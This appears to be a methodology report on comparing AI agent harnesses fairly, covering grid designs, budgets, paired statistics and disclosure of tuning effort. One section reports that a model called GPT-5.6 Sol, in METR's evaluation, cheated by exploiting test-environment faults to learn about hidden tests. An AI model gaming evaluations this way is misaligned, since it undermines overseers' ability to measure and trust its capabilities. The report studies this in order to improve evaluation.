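Average scores can also understate danger when a user can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This matters when the user can recognise a success and failures have minor consequences. The budget b in the definition of capability should then reflect the resources available to a determined user, which may be far more than a benchmark normally allows.

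The harness may matter less for tests of how a model tends to behave than for the tests of capability discussed above. Starace reports that Gringras (2026) compared six frontier models in four configurations and found that configuration had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how hard it can be to establish even a lower bound. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version of it and its unedited reasoning, along with a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Such a guide helps outside evaluators test a model in its native harness without mistakes that would lower its score. METR doesn't say how it used the guide, and the cheating it describes took place in METR's own ReAct harness. Readers therefore can't assume that the estimates reflect the best the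 model could do in Codex.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that harness, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
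| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for a lower bound, provided METR detected all of it. But it probably understates the model's capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Excluding the runs with cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

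METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It based these conclusions mainly on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported them, because its results ranged from half a day to more than eleven days of continuous work.

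That makes the judgement harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI also had to approve the published account under a confidentiality agreement, although METR states the review did not change its conclusions. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A different harness might therefore have changed both how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could solve and how many it tried to solve honestly.

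## How to design a fair comparison with a stronger harness

The right design depends on the question. To compare models, researchers need to keep the harness fixed, and to measure what a stronger harness adds, they need to keep the model fixed. To estimate the most a model can do, they need to try several strong harnesses, pick the one that scores best on one set of tasks, and measure its score on another set, because luck probably inflated the winning score. A leaderboard on which each company enters its own model in its own harness compares complete products, so it doesn't answer any of these questions.

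### A full grid of models and harnesses

In a grid design, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. With only one model, a ten-point gain could mean that the harness is better in general or only that it suits that model.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. On average over four kinds of task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, differences between harnesses for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and reruns for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On data workflows,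 where success was rare, reruns alone accounted for 40%, slightly more than the models. With only one run per combination, the researchers would have counted this rerun variation as interaction.

These shares depend on the choice of models, as does Zhang and colleagues' variance ratio. When Wang and colleagues kept only three of the five models, the ratio of average harness variance to average model variance on the patient-history questions rose from 0.64 to 1.45.

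A grid should also record how often runs produce an answer, not just their scores. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often a run produced any answer, by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness answered, the scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### Adding one part at a time

Starting with a file-only harness and adding one part at each step can show which part caused a gain, whereas comparing a grid of complete harnesses can't.

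| Rung | Added part | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file and write_file only | the baseline |
| 2 | tools to list and search files | no longer having to guess paths |
| 3 | a replace-text tool | no longer having to rewrite whole files |
| 4 | a command that runs the project's tests | feedback from running code |
| 5 | compaction | room for longer attempts |
| 6 | a planning tool with reminders | keeping track of unfinished steps |

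Rung 4 should add a narrow test command, not a shell. A shell can also search and edit, so it would add three parts at once.

The order in which researchers add tools affects how much each tool appears to help. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks with file tools alone, 45% with file tools and search, 55% with file tools and a shell, and 57% with all three. Search adds 15 points if it is added first, but only 2 if the shell is already there. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state the order. Removing one part at a time from the full harness is a useful check.

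Wang and colleagues did this with MH-Lab, a small harness with a switch for each part. They first had to make sure the parts came into use. The production harnesses had summarised their history in only 2–5% of attempts, so testing summaries under those conditions would have shown almost no effect. In MH-Lab they therefore limited the input of each call to 65,536 tokens. Without summaries, 67 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 72 attempts at the browser tasks exceeded this limit, and its score fell by 39 points. Removing the planning feature lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same tasks by 18 points but made no difference to Qwen's. A comparison run with one model may therefore give the wrong answer for another.

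Each rung must change only one thing. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had models look for security flaws in a real program, using either a minimal prompt or a detailed one that included a map of which functions call each other. The detailed prompt with the map raised the severity-weighted number of findings by 86% for a small Gemma model and by 2% for GPT-5.5. That comparison can't show whether the prompt or the map helped Gemma. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the detailed prompt without the map, which is the kind of middle rung a ladder needs.

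### What to hold equal

Every configuration should use the same tasks, model version, reasoning effort, network access, computing resources and grader. Several of these are harder to equalise than they look.

An API can start serving a different version of a model under the same name. This happened during Liu and Han's study, when DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old API name. If a researcher tests one harness in September and the other in October, such a change can look like a harness effect. Alternating runs between the harnesses spreads any change over both.

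The reasoning setting can reverse a result. On their 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B twice per harness with reasoning on and twice with it off. The model scored about 8 points higher in mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code with reasoning on, but about 6 points lower with it off. These gaps are uncertain with so few tasks, but a comparison at one setting may not hold at another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

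Open web access helps some models more than others, because some look up the answers. NIST found that GPT-5 used online solutions on three tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and o3 on one, while the other models tested used none. In Liu and Han's discarded runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models usually fetched the published fix, while the Claude models did so in about 1% of attempts. Web access would also favour the production harness, because a file-only agent can't look anything up online.

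Blocking the network for every harness can still disadvantage one of them. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, which fails offline. Without the program, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks than it did when Liu and Han installed the program in advance. A fair test therefore requires installing everything the harnesses need before blocking the network. NIST also advises evaluators to standardise what agents may and may not do in each benchmark.

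Some conditions will remain unequal. Liu and Han list each of these with a check, such as rerunning one harness with the other's longer time limit, so readers can judge whether the imbalance could explain the result.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A budget can limit tokens, money or time, and the three can favour different harnesses. Suppose harness A uses 1,000,000 input tokens on a task, of which the provider has cached 95%. Harness B uses 300,000, none of them cached, because it rewrites its history at every step. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the cost in fresh-token equivalents is

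A: 50,000 + 950,000 × 0.1 = 145,000
B: 300,000.

A uses more than three times as many tokens as B but costs about half as much, so a token limit would stop A first and a money limit would stop B first. The result also depends on each vendor's prices. When Liu and Han ran their tests, cached input cost 28.7% of the full price from the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3% from DeepSeek.

A time limit can affect models differently from a token limit. In *GateTruth* (2026), which examines benchmarks for hardware design, Claude Haiku used a median of about 208,000 tokens and 112 seconds per task, while GPT-5 used 155,000 tokens and 417 seconds. A tight token limit would therefore hurt Haiku more, while a tight time limit would hurt GPT-5 more. A generous limit may have no effect. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), Claude Code used 2.8 times as many tokens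 as OpenCode, but no configuration averaged more than 15% of its two-hour limit.

A comparison under a tight token limit mostly measures how many tokens each harness uses. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks and counted a success only if its output stayed below a common limit. Without a limit, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent scored within 0.2 points of each other. With a limit of about 7,900 output tokens, they scored 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7% respectively, and the harnesses that normally used less output scored higher. This matters to someone with a small budget, but it does not show that Claude Code makes the model better at repairing software.

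Exact matching is often impossible because nobody knows in advance how many tokens an attempt will need. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared a plain web agent with agents that had extra memory and skill modules. It gave the plain agent up to 15 steps, which usually kept its token total below that of the others. This is a good test of whether the modules are worth their tokens, since the plain agent can use those tokens to attempt more actions. The harness in *GateTruth* checks its limits only between calls, so one long call can exceed the budget. Reports should therefore give actual use as well as the nominal limit.

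Plotting the pass rate against money, tokens or time avoids the need to choose one budget and shows where one harness overtakes another. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on 3D scenes, scored agents at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Over that range, scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points and the order of the configurations changed. *AgentBalance* (2025) draws separate curves for token cost and response time and reports the area under each. The area summarizes a curve in one number, but it depends on where the curve starts and ends.

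A researcher can draw a curve without a separate run for each limit by saving the agent's files after every step and grading them later, as Cim and colleagues did. But an agent that knows it has little time may work differently, so some runs are worth repeating with a real limit.

### A shared harness or each model's own

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that model comparisons should standardise everything outside the model. Benchmarks would keep their own tasks and tools, but a shared harness would format the history, describe tools, interpret replies and handle a full context window. The test environments would be fixed and resettable. The paper compares this to a wind tunnel, which keeps air speed, density and temperature constant so that any difference in the measurements comes from the wing.

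Small differences between harnesses can change a result, which supports the argument for a standard. If a model writes a tool call with an extra comma, a strict harness rejects it and a tolerant one repairs it, so the same reply fails in one test and succeeds in another. To keep the standard from becoming outdated, Zhu and colleagues propose numbered versions and advise against comparing scores across them. They don't want to restrict commercial agents, which are tested to answer a different question: "which agent product performs best end-to-end?"

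A fixed harness removes many accidental differences, but the comparison can still be unfair because developers often train a model in one particular harness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in the R2E-Gym harness, and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. In R2E-Gym the two were nearly tied, at 34.4% and 34.9%. In nano-agent, a minimal harness that neither model had met in training, Devstral-2 led by 63.5% to 31.4%. The choice between these two harnesses would therefore have decided whether the models looked equal or 32 points apart.

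A general harness can also reduce accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, general-purpose harnesses were cheaper than the alternatives in 20 of 24 model comparisons but substantially less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues also reject production harnesses as a common standard, because vendors optimise them for their own models. Salapa (2026) gives an example in *kw-bench*, where the task was to find errors in five years of a fictional company's sales-tax returns, using 62 MB of accounting data, and to deliver corrected figures, a memo and a reusable program. Salapa ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four harnesses for two hours each, and Claude Opus 5.5 in two of them.

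| Harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 0.542 | – |
| micro-cc | 0.528 | 0.9986 |
| Codex | 0.00 | – |
| Claude Code | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Claude Code converted PDF files into page images, which DeepSeek could not use through this connection. The model found a way around this but kept restarting its inventory of the files, and began analysing them only after 99 minutes. Codex defaulted to a context window of 272,000 tokens for unrecognised models, although DeepSeek had a window of a million. Codex also compacted its history through a service that only OpenAI offers, and DeepSeek could not call Codex's editing and search tools. Salapa had to change several of these settings before the runs could start. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code worked without problems and cost almost the same as micro-cc.

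The zeros overstate the difference, because the grader looked only at delivered files and Codex had written a partly working classifier. Salapa, who developed micro-cc, ran only one task, once per harness. In Liu and Han's software repair tests, the same DeepSeek model did about as well in Claude Code as in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. A harness's assumptions about the model it was built for seem to do serious harm only when a task depends on them, such as when the agent must read PDFs or work through a very long history.

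When comparing models, it is usually best to run each one in both a shared harness and its native harness. If the ranking is the same in both, readers can trust it more. A comparison of harnesses should include at least one model from the maker of the production harness, so that readers don't mistake a compatibility problem for a general weakness of that harness.

### Reruns and paired tests

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one example at that setting, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased a sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and the other searched a whole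 folder, and only the run that searched the folder solved the task.

Two harnesses should therefore attempt the same tasks, and the researcher should compare the outcomes task by task. If b tasks pass only in the production harness and c only in the minimal one, the difference in pass rate over n tasks is (b − c) / n. Tasks with the same outcome in both cancel out. When the difference is small, its standard error is approximately

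√(d / n),

where d is the share of tasks with different outcomes. Liu and Han found a median d of 13% on their hard tasks, both between harnesses and between reruns. With 445 tasks and with 50, this gives

√(0.13 / 445) ≈ 1.7 points
√(0.13 / 50) ≈ 5.1 points.

A true gain of 5 points is 2.9 standard errors in the larger test, which has about an 83% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the smaller test, the gain is about one standard error and the chance is about 16%. Pairing the results by task is worthwhile because, at an 80% pass rate, ignoring the pairs would raise the standard error with 445 tasks from 1.7 points to 2.7.

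In a small test, too few tasks may change outcome between harnesses to show a significant difference. With 50 tasks, only six or seven would normally change. The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, calculates how often a fair coin would split those tasks at least as unevenly. If five tasks change, all in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The smallest significant result is six tasks all changing in the same direction.

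A large test can still mislead if each harness runs only once. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 tasks with both mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. In the first run, mini-swe-agent was 0.2 points behind OpenCode. In the second, it was 3.4 points behind, which was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Running each harness k times reduces the part of the standard error that comes from rerun variation to √(d / (k × n)). On 445 tasks, three runs reduce it from 1.7 points to 1.0. For whole-benchmark scores with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 36 for a 1-point gain.

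A fair comparison needs a broad choice of tasks, even if each task is run many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing 52 times on a single task, which measures the variation on that task precisely but gives little information about other tasks. To generalise beyond the benchmark, a researcher should average each task over its runs, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between those averages.

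### An example design

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more software repairs a model completes in a production harness than in a file-only one, and which parts account for the gain. The study could look like this:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 450 repairs published after the models' training data ends, with tests checked by hand |
| Model A | from the maker of the production harness; runs on all six rungs of the ladder and in the production harness |
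| Model B | from another company; runs in the file-only and production harnesses |
| Reruns | three runs of every configuration, in alternating order |
| Budget | $3 per attempt at one price list, with outer limits of 300 model calls and two hours |
| Reply limit | 64,000 tokens in every harness |
| Reasoning effort | the same setting for each model in every harness |
| Network | access to the model only, with all software installed beforehand |
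| Grading | the runner collects the changed files from every run, including unfinished ones, and applies the same hidden tests |
| Score curve | saved files graded at $0.25, $0.50, $1, $2 and $3 |

Model A has seven configurations and model B has two, so the study needs 9 × 450 × 3 = 12,150 attempts. At $0.40 per attempt, roughly what Opus 5.5 cost on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the study would cost about $4,900. Before starting it, the researcher should run a trial on 30 other tasks to find broken connections and limits that are too tight, then freeze both harnesses and write down the decision rule.

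The main result is the average gain for model A at $3, with a 95% interval calculated over tasks. The researcher considers 5 points large enough to matter and commits to these conclusions:

- **Interval entirely above +5:** the production harness has a substantial advantage.
- **Interval entirely between −5 and +5:** the two harnesses are equivalent for practical purposes.
- **Interval entirely below −5:** the file-only harness has a substantial advantage.
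- **Anything else:** the test is inconclusive about whether the difference is substantial.

Researchers should be willing to report the last outcome, an inconclusive result. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a system that divided tax decisions among several agents with a single agent on a similar token budget. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower, but with 40 cases this did not meet the criterion set in advance, and the paper reported the result as inconclusive. Researchers must also fix the margin before the runs, because widening it afterward could make almost any two harnesses look equivalent. Liu and Han changed theirs after seeing part of their data, but they tightened it from 10 points to 5, which made their claim of similarity harder to support.

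The example is large enough for its rule. Suppose 30% of tasks differ between single runs of the two harnesses, 13 points of which are rerun variation. Three runs cut that part to 4.3 points and leave the other 17, so the standard error is

√(0.213 / 450) ≈ 2.2 points,

and the interval extends about 4.3 points either way. A measured gain of 10 points would count as substantial. If the harnesses were really alike and only rerun variation remained, the interval would extend just 1.9 points either way, and any measured difference of up to 3 points would count as equivalent.

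The researcher tests each rung of the ladder against the one below and the production harness against the top rung, then corrects the p-values for these six comparisons. The comparison with the production harness covers everything the ladder left out, such as that harness's instructions and full shell. The researcher then applies the same decision rule to model B as to model A. If only A shows a substantial advantage, the researcher reports a gain for A in that harness and makes no claim about models in general.

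## How to measure and disclose optimisation effort

Suppose a team spends four months on a new harness and an afternoon on a file-only baseline, and the new harness solves 12 percentage points more tasks. During those months the team also read failed runs, reworded instructions and tried settings, and the baseline might have gained several points from the same attention. The team will probably still credit the new harness's design for the gap. Published comparisons can be just as lopsided. The harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined range from about 100 lines of code to about a million.

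Optimisation effort includes people's time, the number of versions tried, the money spent on model calls and the number of times developers looked at the test tasks. A single total would hide the different ways these distort a comparison. Time and money usually produce a better harness, though perhaps not because of the idea the paper is about. Looking at the test tasks can raise the score without making the harness any better at other tasks.

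### Earlier work on unequal tuning

Machine-learning researchers had this problem long before coding agents. Dodge and colleagues argued in *Show Your Work* (2019) that papers usually report the best of many training runs, and that the winner of a comparison can change with the number of runs each side gets. They proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of trials. If a researcher tries N settings and sorts their scores from v₁ (lowest) to v_N (highest), the expected best of k random picks is

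sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i−1)/N)ᵏ].

If three settings score 40, 44 and 50, one random pick scores 44.7 on average, and the better of two picks averages 46.9 when the same setting can be picked twice. A researcher who tried 3 prompts for the baseline and 30 for the new harness could use this formula to compare both at k = 3. The formula doesn't work when each version builds on the last, because the versions aren't interchangeable. In that case, a plot of the best score so far against the number of versions tried is more suitable.

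Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that some celebrated agents had never been compared with a decent baseline. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. The published agents used elaborate procedures to debug, reflect on failures or search through alternatives. One baseline simply asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. A second did the same but made the output slightly more random each time, and a third switched to a more expensive model after a failure.

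The second baseline was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of the three published agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the other cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its own complex agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. Much of the gain credited to reflection and debugging could therefore have come from trying several times. The experiments date from 2024, and the researchers note that the more elaborate methods may still help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

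"AI Agents That Matter" separates the fixed cost of optimising an agent from the variable cost of running it. On a question-answering benchmark, a search for better settings cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the saving covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. A buyer can work out this break-even point only if the developer reports both costs.

### Choosing the best version inflates its score

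Suppose a developer scores k versions of a harness once each on the test tasks and reports the best. If all the versions are equally good, their scores differ only through rerun noise, and the winner is simply the version with the luckiest run. When the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by an average of

σ × e(k),

where e(k) is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses σ = 1.5 points, a typical value for SWE-bench Verified.

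| Versions tried (k) | e(k) | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |
| 60 | 2.32 | 3.5 points |

If the best of 20 versions of a new harness is compared with a baseline that runs only once, the harness would look 2.8 points better on average even with no real advantage. The bias is larger on small benchmarks. If single attempts vary as much on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks as on the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, the noise grows to 1.5 × √(500/89) ≈ 3.6 points, and the best of ten equal versions scores 5.5 points too high on average.

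Rerunning the winner removes this luck, provided the developer reports the new score instead of the winning one. But if the developer added an instruction that helps with one particular test task, the harness will probably solve that task in the rerun too. To remove that advantage, the developer can pick the winner on development tasks and then run it on held-out tasks, which play no part in writing or choosing the harness. This works only if the developer makes no further changes in response to the held-out score, because such changes turn the held-out tasks into development tasks.

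### Automated harness search

In 2026 several groups had AI agents do the tuning, which makes the effort much easier to count.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) gave Claude Code the source code, scores and full records of all earlier harness versions and had it write new ones. A typical search tried about 60 versions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) started with a shell-only harness. In ten rounds over about 32 hours, one agent analysed the failures and another edited the harness's instructions, tools, memory and other parts. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) asked nine models to improve a shell-only harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash within 20 rounds and 48 hours. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) ran a shorter version of the *Agentic Harness Engineering* search, with separate tasks for the search and the final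 test.

| Search | Tasks used in the search | Tasks in the final test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Harness*, text classification | examples from three datasets | held-out examples from the same datasets | 7.7 over the best earlier harness |
| The same harness | as above | nine other datasets | 2.9 over the best earlier harness |
| *Meta-Harness*, mathematics | 250 problems | 200 new problems | 4.7 over no retrieval of solved examples |
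| *Meta-Harness*, Terminal-Bench 2 with Opus 4.6 | 89 tasks | the same 89 tasks | 1.7 over the better starting harness |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks | the same 89 tasks | 7.3 over the shell-only start |
| The same harness | as above | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.4 over the shell-only start |
| *Evo-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 tasks | 448 other tasks from the same five benchmarks | 16.6 over the shell-only start |
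| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | 45 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, plus 10 to choose the winner | 34 others | 0.0 over the shell-only start |

The text and mathematics results are good evidence that a search can find something reusable. The mathematics harness retrieves solved examples for the model to read, and it helped all five models tested, four of which were not used in the search. However, ordinary keyword search achieved most of the same gain, scoring only 1.3 points lower than the harness.

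The Terminal-Bench results are weaker because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, as they disclose. They argue that this is standard practice for the benchmark and that setting tasks aside would leave too few for the search. They also checked the finished code for text copied from particular tasks. But a lead of 1.7 points is about one and a half tasks, and picking the highest-scoring of many versions could easily produce a lead that small by chance.

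In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. With two attempts per task and the noise estimated above, picking the best of ten equally good versions would add about 3.9 points, roughly half of that gain. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the finished harness also raised scores in all five retests with other models or reasoning settings, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. But those retests used the same 89 tasks, so the harness may still contain knowledge of those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved only about two more of the 500 tasks than the original, although it used 12% fewer tokens.

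Huang and colleagues kept the test tasks separate, so their gain of 16.6 points is much harder to attribute to luck. Most of the gain came from questions that require web research, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had written tools for searching the web and reading pages, which the starting harness lacked. The score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. The researchers had also kept only tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the same harness would probably gain less on the full benchmarks. They seem to have run a new search for each of the other models they tested, so that test shows that the method works for several models, but not that one finished harness does.

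Optimisation effort varied greatly between the nine models. GPT-5.6 Sol's search cost more than $500 and reached an overall score of 46.3, while GLM-5.2's reached 43.5 for under $40. DeepSeek V4 Pro's search cost less than a dollar and still raised the score from 29.7 to 39.1. A composite of human-built harnesses scored 47.5.

Wang and colleagues found no average gain on held-out tasks. With 34 tasks and two runs, they could have missed a real gain of a few points, and their search had five rounds instead of ten. They also compared revising the harness with spending the same budget on extra attempts. When the agents had no access to the tests, the average pass rate was 67.4% with harness revision and 68.2% with the starting harness. Making five attempts with the starting harness and letting the model choose among them gave 72.3%. As in *AI Agents That Matter*, simply making extra attempts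 was the better use of the budget.

The search did help on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent could change its memory, skills and tools while playing each game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5% on the 25 public games, compared with 43.3% when it could revise its play but not its harness. Both versions had a budget of 2,000 actions. This optimisation is easy to account for because it all happens during the test and uses the test's budget.

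### A hand-built harness for ARC-AGI-3

Manual tuning is harder to trace. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a Duke University harness that its developers designed around a small set of public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation considers it task-specific overfitting to build a harness with knowledge of the public games and then test it on them.

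The contrast between 97.1% and 0% shows why a harness should not be judged by one game, but it is poor evidence of overfitting because the two games also differ in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 scored 71.4% on TR87 and 0.8% on BP35 in ordinary Claude Code, which was not designed for either game. It reached only 8.8% on BP35 even when it could adapt its harness to the game as it played. Measuring overfitting would require comparing gains on many familiar games with gains on many unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty.

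### What a baseline should receive

A neglected baseline makes any competitor look good, but a baseline with months of tuning is no longer minimal. A baseline should normally receive repairs, which are changes that let the model's work take effect and reach the tests. It should not normally receive task knowledge, which covers changes that give the model information about how to solve the tasks or solve part of them for it. The table applies this distinction to a file-only harness.

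| Change | Give it to the baseline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error after an incomplete tool call instead of crashing | Yes | The model gets a chance to correct the call. |
| Collect the changed files when a run ends | Yes | Otherwise the score includes lost submissions. |
| Raise a reply limit that cuts off file writes | Yes, for both harnesses | The limit can block a correct edit. |
| Keep private reasoning and compact old history | Usually | These are general features, unless the test is about how well the model keeps its own notes. |
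| List the project's files in the prompt | As a second baseline | This removes path guessing, which is one of the handicaps under study. |
| Add a shell or web search | No | This creates a different harness, which needs its own name and score. |
| Add lessons from failures on the test tasks | No | The score would no longer predict performance on new tasks. |
| Write separate instructions for each benchmark | No | The developer has done part of the model's work. |

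Retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings that tripled OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score, are a borderline case. Someone measuring how a new planning tool changes a model's performance should turn them on for the baseline too. Otherwise, some of the measured gain may come from the tool making up for the model's lost memory rather than from better planning.

Separate instructions for each benchmark are a bigger problem, because even testing on held-out tasks doesn't reveal them. The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol built in *Evo-Bench* detects which of two office benchmarks a task comes from and uses a different procedure for each. This helps with new tasks from those two benchmarks but may not help with other office work.

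*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example. Strong models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what characters in a story know and believe. The builders could use only 5% of the data, yet the best harness raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from ordinary code that replaced the model's reasoning, and on one benchmark fixed rules could produce the answers. The 0.91 is therefore a poor estimate of GPT-5.4-mini's own ability to reason about beliefs, although it is an impressive result for the builders and useful to anyone with exactly those tasks.

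If the stronger harness already contains task knowledge, the researcher can add the same knowledge to a copy of the baseline. The remaining gap then comes from the tools and the loop. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports nearly this test. Its finished harness has a memory with 12 lessons on tasks such as cancelling queued jobs and packaging source files. Adding only this memory to the shell-only starting harness raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 75.3%, which is 5.6 of the 7.3 points that the finished harness gained in total. Adding only the new general instructions lowered the pass rate by 2.3 points.

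### A disclosure table

This table can go into a paper as it stands. The entries describe a hypothetical comparison in which one team built both harnesses.

| Item | File-only baseline | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | model A, version of 1 September 2026, high reasoning effort | same |
| Harness version | 1.0, code published | 2.3, code published |
| Prompts | 150 words, published | 1,900 words, published |
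| Tools | read_file, write_file | the same two, plus search, replace-text and a test command |
| Limits per attempt | $3, 300 calls, two hours, 64,000 tokens per reply | same |
| Repairs | error for incomplete calls; runner collects changed files | same |
| Versions scored | 4 | 24 |
| Working time | 10 hours | 160 hours |
| Development spending | $96 | $576 |
| Tasks seen | 60 development tasks, no test tasks | same |
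| Outside help | none | three public articles on tuning for this benchmark |
| Selection rule | best score on the development tasks | same |
| Stopping rule | two versions in a row without improvement | 24 versions, fixed in advance |
| Final runs | three on 450 test tasks, all reported | same |

The spending estimate assumes that each version is run once on the 60 development tasks at $0.40 per attempt, or $24 per version. With so few tasks, the best of 24 equally good versions would score about 8 points too high by chance, so the team should report only the scores from the test tasks.

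The team can also use these figures to check whether the unequal effort matters. The new harness had 20 more versions and 150 more hours of work than the baseline. The team could write 20 more versions of the baseline for another $480 in model calls, plus the working time. If the baseline stops improving, more work on it would probably not have closed the gap. If it keeps improving, the team should report that and claim less for the design. A cheaper check is to compare the fourth version of the new harness with the fourth version of the baseline.

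Researchers should keep the same record when they tune somebody else's method. *HERO* (2026) does this well for its competitor, *Meta-Harness*. It names the model that wrote the candidates and reports three candidates per round, 4 to 11 rounds, and 50 or 100 examples for diagnosing failures. The search stopped when the budget ran out, and the original harness stayed in place if no candidate beat it.

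### Existing disclosure proposals

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for every benchmark submission. It has seven parts:

- **Execution:** the test environment, network access, and time and step limits
- **Tools:** the tool list, their descriptions and the format of error messages
- **Context:** the size limit, and how the harness summarises or retrieves history
- **Scheduling:** the loop, retries and stopping rule
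- **Observability:** the logs and other records the harness keeps
- **Verification:** checks on the model's output
- **Governance:** permissions and points that require human approval

One paper includes a completed card describing the most elaborate harness in its experiment, with entries such as 50 steps, a context limit of 32,000 tokens and three attempts after a failed call. It also recommends that evaluators report how often a run recovers from an error within a given number of steps, how much task-relevant information stays in the context, and how long a correction takes to reach the model.

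The card describes the finished harness in more detail than the table above, and a careful paper would include both. But the card has no place for versions tried, hours worked or tasks seen during development, so two harnesses could have equally complete cards even if one took an afternoon to develop and the other took a year. The same paper reports totals of $215.79 and 261 million tokens for the selected final runs, but these exclude the cost of developing the three harnesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop someone from choosing a harness that favours a particular result.

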